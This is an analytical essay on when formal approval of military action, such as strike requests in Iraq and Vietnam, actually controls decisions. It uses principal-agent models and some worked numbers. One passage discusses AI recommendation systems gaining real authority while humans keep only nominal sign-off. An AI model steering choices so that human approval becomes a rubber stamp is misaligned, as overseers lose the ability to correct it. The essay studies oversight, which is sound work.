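# When Formal Approval of Military Action Controls the Decision, and When It Does Not

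## What makes an approval nominal or substantive

An approval requirement is a rule that a named person or body must consent before a force acts. Armed forces use such rules at every level. A battalion may need its headquarters' consent to fire artillery near a town, and an allied air force may need the consent of the government whose territory it flies over. Some automated systems are also designed to require a person's consent before they take certain steps. The requester is the force or program that proposes the action, and the approver is the person or body whose consent the rule requires.

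A rule requiring approval establishes who must consent, but not whether that consent affects the decision. Approval is substantive when consent depends on the merits of the request and a refusal would change what happens. It is nominal if either condition is missing. An approver who studies each proposal and stops the bad ones meets both conditions. One who signs whatever arrives fails the first, and one whose objections don't stop the action fails the second. Nominal and substantive approval can look identical on paper because both produce the same signed form.

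### Command, advice and partnership

No senior commander can direct every platoon, so commanders delegate tasks to subordinates, along with the authority to decide how to do them, but reserve certain decisions. Subordinates need approval for those reserved decisions. One standard form of delegated authority is operational control. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as organising and employing forces, "assigning tasks, designating objectives, and giving authoritative direction". The entry for *operational control* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, limits it to specific missions, usually bounded by function, time or location, and does not allow the commander to split off parts of the force for separate employment. So even an officer with operational control of a unit may need someone else's consent for some uses of it.

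None of this authority extends to a partner force, meaning a local or foreign force that fights for a shared purpose under its own commanders. An adviser is an officer posted to such a force to help it plan and fight. A participant's account from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, described the work of American teams with the Iraqi security forces (ISF) as "influencing ISF without any authority over ISF". An Iraqi general was free to reject an American colonel's advice. But American aircraft flew under American command, so a partner that wanted them had to ask for them.

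### The path of a strike request

The campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which the United States led from 2014, shows what asking involved. Tarini, Haberman and Zeman (2021), in *The Air War Against the Islamic State*, a RAND study, describe two routes. Planned targets, usually fixed ones, took three to six weeks to prepare. Most strikes went by a faster route, for targets that turned up too late for planning:

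1. A partner unit on the ground reported a target, or a strike cell or an aircrew spotted one. (A strike cell was a room of air controllers and other specialists at a secure base behind the front.)
2. The strike cell checked that the target was legitimate and that an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, then matched a weapon to it.
3. In Iraq, an American officer with "target engagement authority", at first a one-star general, and an Iraqi or Kurdish government official decided whether US forces could attack.
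4. The aircraft struck, anywhere from minutes to hours after the report.

BuzzFeed News' *This Is How Ground Troops In Mosul Are Calling US Airstrikes* describes the requester's end of this path. An Iraqi special forces colonel named Arkan sat on a rooftop with maps, a tablet and several radios, took reports from troops in the streets, and passed coordinates to coalition officers in an operations centre far from the fighting. Military Times' *Inside the anti-Islamic State air campaign command center* (2016) describes the approver's end. A general looked at an oil well with no civilians around it and two attack planes close by, asked a military lawyer whether he had any legal concerns, and consented after the lawyer said he had none.

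The third step is less clear than the list suggests, because sources disagree about who gave final approval. Tarini and her colleagues describe the American and the Iraqi or Kurdish official as deciding together, which would make it a dual key, an arrangement in which two separate authorities must both consent. An unnamed US officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Effective Support or Over Reliance on Airpower in Iraq?* likewise spoke of working with Iraqi officials to approve every strike that helped Iraqi troops advance. But in The Daily Signal's *Inside the US Air War Against ISIS*, an American general gives final approval, and the Iraqi representatives only inform the decision by handling "deconfliction", which means keeping strikes clear of friendly forces. We would need to know what happened when an Iraqi official objected to tell which account is right.

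Who could approve strikes also changed during the war. A tactical directive of late 2016 let the commanders of some advisory teams approve strikes that had earlier needed a general. Modern War Institute's *By, With, and Through Will Not Save US Forces from Direct Combat* counts this among the steps that sped up the campaign. An adviser named Browning, who worked with an Iraqi brigade, said in Arab News' *Washington changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight* that such support would previously "have gone through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad". Yet Tarini and colleagues found that even after ground commanders gained this authority, strike cells still approved the vast majority of air strikes because they were generally faster.

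### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In a large company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives themselves often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole take the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who noticed that officials can exert substantial control over a bureaucracy in which they own nothing. That control comes from information. Aghion and Tirole show in a formal model that a superior who knows little about a proposal, and whose aims are not too far from the subordinate's, may do worse by interfering than by approving it.

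In their setting the superior can always overrule the subordinate, but this is often untrue between allies or between a headquarters and a distant unit. A formal right can therefore be empty either because its holder knows too little to use it or because nobody obeys when the holder does use it. A host government that learns of strikes from the news has authority only on paper, as does a general who signs every file when there are too many to read.

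Real authority without a recognised right is just as common. In the battle for Tikrit in the spring of 2015, the Iraqi offensive gave a prominent role to Shia militias, some of them aligned with Iran, and the United States refused to provide them with air support. Nobody had given the coalition a right to approve an Iraqi operation on Iraqi soil, and the operation began without its approval. It then stalled. According to Tarini and colleagues, the coalition sent aircraft only after the Iraqi government had met its condition that the militias withdraw, and the strikes got the offensive moving again. The coalition could veto only the use of its aircraft, but this gave it considerable influence over who took part in the operation and whether it succeeded, though not over the decision to start. The United States later gained a similar position when Ukraine relied on American coordinates for its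 rocket strikes.

In the remaining combinations, a commander who holds the right to decide, knows the facts and is obeyed has both sorts of authority, while an adviser whom the partner force ignores has neither.

### The counterfactual test

In all of these arrangements, an approval is substantive if the action would have been different had the approver judged it wrong. If the strike would have gone ahead regardless, the approval is nominal, even if the approver was conscientious and the strike was a good one.

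Willingness to refuse bad requests is not enough to make an approval substantive, because an approver who never reads the requests never judges any of them wrong. To stop a bad request, the approver has to notice the fault and refuse because of it, and the refusal has to change what the requester does. In an invented example, an approver notices 90 percent of faults but refuses only half of those requests, because refusing would anger an ally, and 80 percent of the refusals change what the requester does. The approval requirement then changes the outcome for 36 percent of bad requests (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36), which is some protection, but not much. If any of the three factors is zero, so is the product. Approval by a well-informed person whose refusals are always ignored is therefore as nominal as approval by someone who never reads the requests.

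This is why approval can be more or less nominal, and why extra layers of approval can add less protection than one would expect. In the U.S. Army's article *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve*, Army captain Alexander Pagliughi describes how his team took intelligence on a possible target, built a "target packet" to identify it clearly as a valuable military target, and briefed it to a commanding general. The article credits this multi-level system with helping to prevent civilian casualties, and it may well have done so. But a general who sees only the packet is relying on a file assembled to make the case for the strike, and if the underlying intelligence is mistaken, the general can repeat the team's error. A layer adds protection to the extent that it brings in a fact, or a willingness to refuse, that the layer below lacked.

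The same approver's consent can also be nominal for some actions and substantive for others, as the Iraqi government's approval of coalition flights shows. In emergencies, Iraq did not require individual permission for each incident and had authorised help in advance to any coalition or Iraqi troops in danger, a coalition spokesman said in Task & Purpose's *The US military does not need Iraqi permission*. Such blanket approval, given in advance to a whole class of actions, leaves no room to judge a particular mission. For other flights, the approval requirement constrained the coalition. Drawing on a Pentagon inspector general's report, Shawn Snow wrote in a Military Times article on the fallout from suspected Israeli air strikes in Iraq that requiring Iraqi approval before coalition aircraft launched had reduced the time available for surveillance.

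Fewer hours of surveillance could mean that Iraqi officials examined flight requests and turned some down, but they could equally mean that crews sat waiting for an answer or that planners stopped asking. A requirement that merely slows everything down changes what happens, but it falls short of substantive approval because it affects good and bad requests alike.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

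An approval rate of 98 or 99 percent doesn't show whether an approver matters. The approver may be a rubber stamp, but the rate can also be high because requesters choose what to send and learn what passes. If a headquarters reliably rejects strikes near hospitals, units stop proposing them, and its approval rate climbs towards 100 percent because it has so much influence.

Requesters also apply standards of their own. During the Mosul fighting, Colonel Arkan asked for a strike to destroy a road before a truck bomb could use it. He then learned that the strike would probably hurt civilians and cancelled the request himself. "These are our own people," he told BuzzFeed News. A tally of refusals would not include this case, even though a judgement on the merits stopped the strike. We also can't infer much from the episode about whether the distant operations centre would have approved the request.

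In an invented example, two approvers each accept 98 of every 100 requests. An inspector slips ten deliberately faulty requests into each one's queue. The first approver catches nine and the second catches one.

Their records can match because different combinations of three unknowns can produce the same approval rate. The share of requests that an approver refuses is *fc* + (1 − *f*)*r*, where *f* is the share of requests that are faulty, *c* is the share of faulty requests that the approver catches, and *r* is the share of sound requests that the approver refuses by mistake. If neither approver ever refuses a sound request, the vigilant approver's two refusals per 100 requests imply about 2.2 faulty requests, of which the approver lets through about 0.2. The other approver's two refusals imply 20 faulty requests, of which that approver lets through 18. The records can also match when both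 approvers face the same stream of requests. Suppose ten requests in every thousand are faulty and each approver refuses twenty. The vigilant one refuses nine faulty requests and eleven sound ones, while the other refuses one faulty request and nineteen sound ones and approves the remaining nine faulty requests.

Ten planted requests are enough to detect a difference this large, though not to tell an approver who catches nine in ten from one who catches seven. If the two approvers were equally vigilant, a split this lopsided would arise by chance about once in 900 trials (by Fisher's exact test).

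### Better measures

Planting an error in a request comes closest to showing whether an approver would refuse a bad one. But approvers who expect a test look harder than usual, a clumsy plant is easier to spot than a real mistake, and someone has to stand ready to halt the planted action if the approver lets it through. The test also doesn't show whether a refusal would have held against a determined requester.

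Refusals and changes are easier to collect. Changes count because an approver who gets a smaller bomb, a later hour or a different aim point has altered the action without refusing it. The reasons for these decisions matter as much as their number. Janes (2022) reported that Iraq's Joint Operations Centre had denied a special operations brigade's requests for Iraqi air force support earlier that year, and then in May approved Iraqi strikes that the force's own controllers directed. The denials are good evidence that the centre could refuse, but they look more like a policy towards a class of request than a judgement on each target. A refusal that ignores the merits is no better evidence of scrutiny than an automatic approval.

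The share of missions that drop no weapon also doesn't show how often approvers refuse requests. Tarini and colleagues report that between August 2014 and May 2015, only 26 percent of the coalition's air-to-ground missions dropped a weapon. The other 74 percent include both flights on which an approver turned down a request and flights on which nobody found a target, since most crews took off without an assigned target and searched for one in the air.

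What the requester does after a refusal often reveals more about whether the approval is substantive than the refusal itself. The requester may drop the action, resubmit it with better documentation, describe it as something else, or take it to another approver. The Iraqi brigade's controllers had trained to work with both Iraqi and coalition aircraft, so a denial from the Joint Operations Centre stopped Iraqi jets from striking a target but did not necessarily prevent a coalition strike.

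The time spent on a request is better evidence that an approval was nominal than that it was substantive. An approver who spends ten seconds on a twenty-page file has not read it, but a long delay can have causes other than careful review. The American air commander said that authorisation took minutes on average in the battle for the Syrian town of Kobani, whereas in Iraq it often took hours. Strikes in Syria needed no clearance from a host government, which saved time, but Tarini and colleagues also point to a clear front line at Kobani, which made it easier to tell friend from enemy. Some of the extra hours in Iraq may have gone into scrutiny and others into finding the right official.

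Requests that units never make are the hardest to measure. Interviewing requesters can help, as can comparing what units propose before and after a new approver arrives. In some cases the unit wisely abandoned the action. In others it acted without going through the process, and the approver's files will have no record of this. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) proposes audits after strikes to deter units from circumventing the targeting process. Auditors can start from the strikes that took place and trace what approval, if any, each one had.

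## Why an uninformed approver accepts or refuses: a formal model

An approver who can't tell whether a request is sound may still have a good reason to accept or refuse it. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority explains why such an approver might accept. It can also explain refusal with one change to its assumptions, and that change matters a great deal for military approvals.

### Two people and a choice of projects

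In economics, the "principal" has the right to decide and the "agent" works for her. (Aghion and Tirole make the principal "she" and the agent "he".) Here the principal is the approver and the agent is the requester. They can carry out one project from a list, or none. Each project brings the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as better career prospects or an easier job. Doing nothing brings both zero.

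At first all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. So both people have a reason to investigate. The agent learns what every project is worth with probability *e*, and the principal does with probability *E*. Otherwise, each learns nothing. These probabilities also measure effort, because each person chooses how hard to look. The burden of that effort is *g_A*(*e*) for the agent and *g_P*(*E*) for the principal, and both rise more and more steeply as effort increases.

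The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth *b* to him. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal receives *αB* on average, where *α* is above 0 and at most 1. *α* measures congruence, or how well his choice serves her, and *β* measures how well her choice serves him. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and *α* and *β* both equal the chance that the two people prefer the same one.

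The agent makes a proposal and the principal decides, which leaves three possible outcomes:

1. The principal knows the payoffs, with probability *E*. She picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed.
2. Only the agent knows them, with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. He proposes his favourite and she accepts it.
3. Neither knows them, with probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*). Nothing goes ahead.

The principal accepts in the second case because the agent's proposal is worth *αB*, which is positive, while doing nothing is worth zero and a blind pick is worth less than zero. The agent has therefore made the decision, although the principal still has the formal right to make it.

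### How hard each of them looks

Adding up the outcomes gives each person's expected payoff:

Principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g_P*(*E*)

Agent: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g_A*(*e*)

Each person increases effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. These are the first-order conditions, in which *g*′ stands for the cost of a little more effort:

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g_P*′(*E*)

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g_A*′(*e*)

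The left side of the first condition is what the principal gains by knowing the payoffs. She gets *B* instead of the *αeB* she could expect from accepting whatever the agent proposes. The harder he works and the closer his aims are to hers, the less reason she has to learn the payoffs herself.

In the second condition, the agent benefits from searching only when the principal hasn't learned the payoffs herself, since otherwise she decides without him. Her scrutiny therefore discourages his search. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, such as checks on taxpayers, where everyone knows in advance what counts as cheating and closer checks improve behaviour. Military approval can involve both. A headquarters is monitoring its units when it checks whether they followed the rules, but if it also chooses the targets, the units may stop looking for them.

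### A worked example

Suppose *B* = *b* = 1, and the costs are *kE*²/2 for the principal and *e*²/2 for the agent. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real headquarters. The two conditions become 1 − *αe* = *kE* and 1 − *E* = *e*, and their solution is *E* = (1 − *α*)/(*k* − *α*) and *e* = 1 − *E*.

With *α* = 0.5 and *k* = 2, *E* is 1/3 and *e* is 2/3. The principal makes her own choice in 1/3 of cases. The agent's proposal goes through unexamined with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and no project goes ahead in the remaining 2/9 of cases. Of the projects that do go ahead, the agent chose 4/7, or about 57 percent.

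A higher *k* represents a principal with too much to do. If her cost depends on her total effort across several identical subordinates, going from one subordinate to five has the same effect as raising *k* from 2 to 10. The table compares this overloaded principal with one who has a single, highly congruent subordinate. Its last two columns use the simplest version of the model, in which *α* is the chance that the principal and subordinate prefer the same project.

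| | *E* | *e* | Agent's choice, as a share of adopted projects | Agent's proposals that the principal accepts | Adopted projects that an informed principal would have replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2, *α* = 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 57% | 83% | 29% |
| *k* = 10, *α* = 0.5 (overloaded) | 5% | 95% | 94% | 97% | 47% |
| *k* = 2, *α* = 0.9 (congruent) | 9% | 91% | 90% | 99% | 9% |

The overloaded principal approves 97 percent of projects and the principal with a congruent agent approves 99 percent, and in both cases the agent makes most of the decisions. Although these rates are similar, nearly half of the projects the overloaded principal approves are ones she would have replaced had she known more, compared with about one in eleven for the other principal.

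Overload also leaves the principal slightly better off in this example. Her expected payoff rises from about 0.44 when *k* is 2 to 0.49 when *k* is 10, because the agent searches much harder once he expects her not to interfere. If she could commit to never looking, he would search until he was certain to find something, and she would get 0.5. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation in their model always gives the superior more subordinates than she can properly attend to, because being too busy makes her promise not to interfere believable. Applying this advice to air strikes would be reckless, because the agent's proposals in the example never leave the principal worse off than doing nothing.

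### Other sources of a subordinate's authority

Urgency gives the agent real authority because investigating takes time. In Aghion and Tirole's treatment, the principal begins to investigate only when the proposal arrives, and the proposal brings no benefit until she decides. Suppose a unit requests air support in a fight that will end at a known time, each minute of support is worth the same, and her inquiries have about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding each minute. (This simplifies their formula, which also discounts later benefits and lets inquiries become less productive.) With *α* at 0.5, investigating for another minute is worth the delay only while more than ten minutes of fighting remain. She will investigate for up to twenty minutes if the fight has thirty left, and accept at once if it has ten. With *α* at 0.9, the cut-off is ninety minutes, so she will approve most urgent requests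 from a trusted unit without checking them.

Urgency may also give the agent a reason to delay a proposal the principal would dislike, because she will then have less time to overrule him. She may in turn learn to distrust late proposals. Aghion and Tirole raise this possibility but do not model it.

Adding superiors can also weaken scrutiny. Suppose two principals want the same thing, share the profit equally and can both act on whatever either learns. Each gets only half the benefit of investigating, and the other may already have investigated. With *k* = 2 and *α* = 0.5, the chance that at least one of them knows the payoffs is about 25 percent, compared with 33 percent for a single principal, and the agent's share of adopted projects rises from 57 to 69 percent. If the cost of investigating rises steeply enough, however, adding principals increases scrutiny. The result also depends on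 the principals having the same aims. Principals who want different things and each hold a veto, as in a dual key arrangement, have more reason to investigate for themselves and are more likely to refuse. But if they decide by discussion, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

In the model, better performance measurement weakens the principal's control. An agent whose pay depends on results searches harder, so the principal can trust his proposals more and investigates less. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s. Its corporate office ran the long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses and otherwise left them mostly alone, but it was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. The military equivalent would need a measure that captures what the approver cares about. An approver who gives a unit more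 freedom because of its count of targets destroyed has learned little about whom else it hit.

A superior may also build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on serious matters. She lets minor proposals pass even when she knows she would have chosen differently, which encourages her subordinates to keep making them. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the superior has the facts and deliberately holds back, even though her approval controls the decision only on serious matters.

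Aghion and Tirole's abstract also lists "lenient rules", though the paper has no section on them. The closest arrangement in the paper is contingent delegation, in which the agent starts a project without prior approval and the principal can stop it later at some cost. The principal then intervenes only when the project is bad enough to justify that cost. This might suit a patrol or a siege, which headquarters can call off halfway. Headquarters cannot stop a strike after the bomb has fallen, which is one reason to require approval beforehand.

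The same equations can describe a machine that makes recommendations. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the principal's effort with the reliability of an AI system, so *E* becomes the chance that the system identifies the option the principal would prefer. A human who keeps the final decision then searches until (1 − *βE*)*b* = *g_A*′(*e*). With the costs from the worked example and both *E* and *β* at 0.9, the human's effort is 0.19, compared with 1 when there is no system.

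Athey and colleagues also consider a system that decides for itself and turns to the human only when it finds no answer. In their example, with *α* at 0.9, installing a system that succeeds less than about 89 percent of the time leaves the organisation worse off than having none, because the human has "fallen asleep at the wheel". These figures depend on the assumed costs, and experiments would have to test whether real people behave this way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a related point about managers who sign off on a system's proposals. If the system chooses which options they see and frames the trade-offs, it can acquire real authority even though the managers keep the formal right to decide.

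### Tests in the laboratory

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned the model into a computer game played by 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Each principal and agent faced 36 cards, one of which lay face up and was worth 10 points to both players. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was worth 40 points to the principal, another was worth 40 to the agent and either 20 or 35 to the principal, and the other 33 were worth nothing. Both players could buy a better chance of seeing all the cards. The agent then recommended a card and the principal chose one, unless she had given the agent the choice at the start.

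The players recommended and chose cards much as the model predicts, and their behaviour changed in the predicted directions when the payoffs changed. But those in control searched more than was profitable, and between 30 and 50 percent of subordinates did not search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing. Principals delegated in only about 40 percent of the cases in which delegating would have raised their expected earnings, and they became less willing to delegate again after an agent had overruled them. If officers resemble these students, approvers will scrutinise requests more than the model predicts, and some requesters will put less work into preparing them.

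Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens (2010), in *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes*, tested whether superiors stay ignorant on purpose. A manager decided whether to pay for monitoring, and the worker saw her decision before choosing whether to gather information. Managers monitored most when the worker's interests were close to their own but not identical. If interests were identical, the manager had nothing to correct, and if they were far apart, a monitored worker would expect the manager to overrule him and so would not gather information. This suggests that approvers may not concentrate on the requesters they have most reason to distrust.

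Neither experiment shows whether an uninformed approver would accept a dangerous request. In Fehr and colleagues' game, an uninformed principal who accepted the agent's favourite card got at least 20 points, compared with 10 for the face-up card. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues also set the payoffs so that a manager who had not monitored did best by following the worker's recommendation.

### When ignorance leads to refusal

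Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that automatic consent depends on assuming the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. This assumption often fails for requests to use force, because a mistaken strike is usually much worse than no strike.

Suppose that a request is good with probability *q*. The approver gains *G* if she accepts a good request, loses *L* if she accepts a bad one, and gets zero if she refuses. Accepting is then worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is positive only if

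*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

When *L* is zero, the threshold is zero and the approver accepts everything, as in the original model. When a bad strike does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is 0.8. An approver who knows only that 70 percent of a unit's requests are good should then refuse them all, which stops the good strikes along with the bad. One who knows only that 90 percent are good should accept them all. Neither has looked at any of the requests, and by the counterfactual test both approvals are nominal.

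UN officials who turned down requests for air strikes in Bosnia in the 1990s may have examined each one closely, or they may simply have thought, like the first approver, that the possible losses were too large. But if any refusal, right or wrong, carries a penalty *C* for the approver, perhaps because it angers an ally, her threshold for accepting falls to (*L* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*). With *L* = 4*G* and *C* = 2*G* the threshold is 0.4, and once *C* is larger than *L* she will accept anything.

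The threshold also affects how much the approver gains from reading the file. Let *G* be 1 and *L* be 4, and suppose that a check reveals for certain whether a request is good. If 99 percent of a unit's requests are good, she would accept without checking, so a check saves her an expected loss of 0.04. If only 10 percent are good, she would refuse without checking, so a check gives her an expected gain of 0.1 from good requests she would have refused. A check is most valuable when 80 percent of requests are good, where it is worth 0.8. An approver with limited time should check the requests she is in real doubt about, and she may reasonably accept or refuse the rest automatically.

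The approver's default response also affects what the requester tells her. Aghion and Tirole ask when an agent would volunteer information that makes the principal's own investigation easier. If she accepts proposals she hasn't examined, helping her can hurt the agent, because a principal who knows more may overrule him. He gains from her being informed only if *β* is greater than *e*. In the first worked example *e* is 2/3, so an agent with *β* at 0.5 would withhold the information. An agent who holds the right to decide cannot be overruled, so in the model he always benefits when the principal knows more.

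But if the principal refuses proposals she hasn't examined, the agent gains nothing by staying silent. In the footnote's example, one of three serious projects would harm the principal, and she can verify whatever the agent shows her. She withholds consent until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project, then lets him choose between the other two. A headquarters that consents only when the file contains proof that no civilians are near the target would use its authority in the same way. It would know almost nothing else about the operation, but its approval would be substantive on the point it checks.

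### Promises to approve

A superior who wants her subordinates to show initiative may promise to approve whatever they propose. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that inside an organisation she can only promise this. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top, and the subordinate's decision rights are "loaned not owned" (quoted in Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues). No contract enforces the superior's promise, but she keeps it as long as the relationship is worth more to her than what she would gain by breaking it.

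Whether a superior should keep a promise to approve depends on how many more requests she expects. Suppose, as a simplification, that her subordinate's trust is worth 1 to her on each request, because he works harder when he expects her to approve. He then proposes something that would leave her worse off by 4. If she refuses, she avoids that loss but loses his trust for good. Ignoring any discount for the future, she should keep her promise only if she expects more than four further requests from him. An officer in the last week of a posting has less reason to keep such a promise than one who has just arrived, and an ally who expects the partnership to end soon has even less.

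Baker and colleagues point out that a superior's temptation to renege also depends on what she knows. If she reads every proposal, she will sometimes find a terrible one and want to stop it, but if she reads none, she can judge them only by their average and is never tempted when that average is good. She is therefore most likely to keep her promise if she doesn't read the proposals. While she keeps it, her approval is nominal by her own choice. But she can still take the decision back, and a subordinate who has grown used to automatic consent may get no warning before she does.

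### What the models leave out in war

These models include only the approver's own gains and losses, so harm to civilians near a target counts only to the extent that she cares about them or has to answer for it. Suppose a mistaken strike does four units of harm for every unit that a good strike gains, but the approver feels only one of the four. Her threshold is then 0.5 when it should be 0.8, and she will accept some requests that do more harm than good on average, even though she has correctly weighed her own gains and losses.

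Aghion and Tirole discuss a related problem, harm to third parties. They report a growing view among legal specialists that courts should hold directors or parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control over each one. Applied to an armed force, this view would put more of the blame on a general who approved three strikes in a day than on one who approved three hundred. It would also give headquarters a perverse incentive to keep its approvers busy.

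The models also include no enemy, and a project's value in them does not depend on the approver's rule. In war, an opponent who notices that a headquarters never approves strikes near schools can move his guns next to one. The proportion of good requests then changes in response to the approver's policy, so a threshold based on last month's requests may be wrong for this month's.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal replaces the agent's project with a better one, and the agent carries it out. But an approver who refuses a strike may have nothing better to offer, and the unit that requested the strike still faces whatever prompted the request.

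For military purposes, the model's most serious omission is deception. A principal in the model learns either everything or nothing, and she knows which. Hard evidence is always genuine because she can verify it without effort, and she treats anything she can't verify as only a suggestion. A real approver may read a detailed file, believe she understands the target, and be wrong because someone below her made a mistake or falsified the record. Because she doesn't know she is uninformed, she won't be as cautious as an uninformed approver should be.

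## What the approver knows: strike requests in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Iran

An approver usually learns about a target from the people who want to strike it, as did the general who saw only his team's target packet. With only their file, she can check formal requirements, such as whether the coordinates match the map, whether the aim point is far enough from the nearest marked village, and whether the lawyer has signed. She needs information from another source to find out whether the people in a photograph are soldiers.

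Even a powerful approver can find such facts hard to get. In mid-1963, officials in Washington kept tight control over crop destruction in South Vietnam, where the United States was helping the government fight the communist Viet Cong. Project CHECO, the US Air Force's programme for documenting its air operations in Southeast Asia, records that in June the embassy in Saigon asked for discretion over crop destruction on about 3,000 acres. A senior embassy official and the American commander, General Paul Harkins, were both satisfied that the Viet Cong controlled the area and had no other food nearby. But these assurances came from the people asking for permission, and anyone who doubted them would have needed another source of information about who farmed the fields.

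When a requester and an approver rely on the same map, the approver's second opinion adds less if more of the errors come from the map. Suppose that a share *s* of faulty requests comes from errors in a source they share, and that the approver can't notice any of these. If she notices each of the other faults with probability *d*, she catches (1 − *s*)*d* of all faulty requests. With invented values of 0.8 for *s* and 0.7 for *d*, she catches 14 percent. If she noticed every fault outside the shared source, this would rise only to 20 percent, while cutting *s* to 0.4 would raise it to 42 percent with *d* still at 0.7.

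### The province chief's eyes

In South Vietnam, the rules gave province chiefs, who ran the provinces for the government in Saigon, a say over bombardment. Vietnam Veterans for Factual History, an American advocacy group, summarises the rules from a US military document dated January 1975. Gunners could use indirect fire (firing at a target they cannot see) only after the chief of the province where the shells would land had approved it. Commanders in contact with the enemy in uninhabited country could request direct artillery fire without asking him. Lester (1997) likewise writes in *Mosquitoes to Wolves*, a history of the airmen who directed air strikes, that province chiefs had the authority to approve strikes in their own areas.

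Several people besides the approver handled a request before it reached an aircraft. In 1962, according to Project CHECO, the Vietnamese selected the targets, two operations centres checked them, and a Vietnamese controller in a light aircraft marked them for the bombers. *Rules of Engagement, November 1969* (Elder and Melly, 1973), a later study for the same programme, describes the system of the early 1970s. A target management officer at Seventh Air Force, the American air headquarters, checked that a target fell within the rules before planners assigned aircraft to it. A forward air controller, an airman who circled over the battlefield, then directed most strikes. Pilots had orders to abort rather than risk breaking a rule, whatever the controller told them, and one wing in Thailand gave its pilots a fifty-question exam on the rules.

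Most of these steps tested form. Knowing exactly what the rules allow against an enemy-held village doesn't tell anyone whether the enemy holds it.

The province chief depended heavily for that on the forward air controllers, whom Lester calls his "eyes". But controllers also located targets, marked them and helped destroy them, so the approver and the requester often relied on the same observer. A province chief could add what he knew himself, such as which hamlets had sided with the government, or he could ask a local official. How much he could learn this way depended on the province. Folkman, in *Air Support in Quang Ngai Province*, describes Quang Ngai, on the coast in the north of the country, as one of the strongest Viet Cong areas, where the enemy stiffly resisted efforts to gain control of the population. An official has few people to ask in villages his government doesn't control,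 which are the ones airmen are most likely to want to bomb.

The journalist Jonathan Schell saw the results in 1967. *Seeing the Reality of the Vietnam War, 50 Years Late* recalls the weeks he spent in the back seats of forward air controllers' planes over parts of two provinces. He watched pilots designate targets as enemy from the air, and he also interviewed a province chief. He found that 70 percent of the villages in Quang Ngai lay in ruins, according to a review of *The Military Half*, his book about those weeks (Kirkus Reviews, 1968).

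The 70 percent covers bombing, shelling and ground fighting together, so we can't use it to work out how much of the damage a province chief had approved. But destruction on that scale is hard to reconcile with a well-informed official weighing each strike. The chiefs may have judged it justified, but it seems more likely that they often consented without knowing much, or that a good deal of the fire was covered by exceptions and advance approvals, so nobody had to ask them.

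Official inspections could also be limited to procedure. In April 1962 General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, looked into allegations of indiscriminate bombing, a concern the State Department had raised earlier that year. He and his staff examined how the control system worked, judged it solid and found nothing to support claims of carelessness. Their findings are some evidence that crews followed the procedure, but weak evidence about who was bombed, and LeMay was inspecting his own service.

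### Consent for a whole zone

Under blanket approval, crews did not have to request permission for each strike. In what Americans called a free fire zone, the South Vietnamese authorities had consented in advance to fire anywhere within its boundaries. Charlie Company's *The Rules of Engagement* (2020), a page on a veterans' site, lists two conditions. The zone needed prior approval from South Vietnamese political authorities, and every other rule of engagement still applied inside it. Senator Barry Goldwater had the rules entered in the *Congressional Record*. On paper, a crew over a free fire zone still had to avoid harming civilians, but it had to recognise them without help from an official who might have known who they were.

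Advance consent depends on a forecast of who will be in the zone, and that forecast can go out of date. If a farmer walked back to her field, the original approval could become wrong without anyone having to review it. When the American command revised its rules in December 1971, it noted that civilians had become "less inclined to observe curfews and restricted areas". Elder and Melly quote this as one reason the command wanted more care with firepower.

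Suppose that 2 of every 100 groups of people airmen see in a new zone are civilians, and that a year later, after families have gradually returned, 30 are. An approver using the 80 percent threshold from the earlier example would rightly accept strikes in the new zone, where 98 percent of the groups are enemy, but refuse them a year later, when 70 percent are. Under blanket approval, airmen would not have to ask her again before the later strikes.

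Zones can match conditions on the ground if someone keeps redrawing them. In neighbouring Laos, the American embassy cleared what Elder and Melly call special operating areas, where aircraft could attack any enemy military activity without a forward air controller. There were two at the end of 1969 and seven by June 1972, and their boundaries moved with the front. For part of February 1972, controllers directed all strikes in one area during daylight, and the looser rules applied after dark. The purpose was largely to keep bombs off friendly troops, whose commanders, unlike civilians, had a channel for reporting where they were.

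### Refusals, delays and bad information

Lack of approval did stop some strikes. Project CHECO describes a 1962 mission on which the Vietnamese controller did not arrive to mark the target. The American instructor pilots could see a firefight below them and an officer in a jeep pointing out the enemy's position, but they dropped their bombs in the ocean. The rule stopped the strike even though nobody had judged the target to be a bad one, and the men on the ground may have needed the help.

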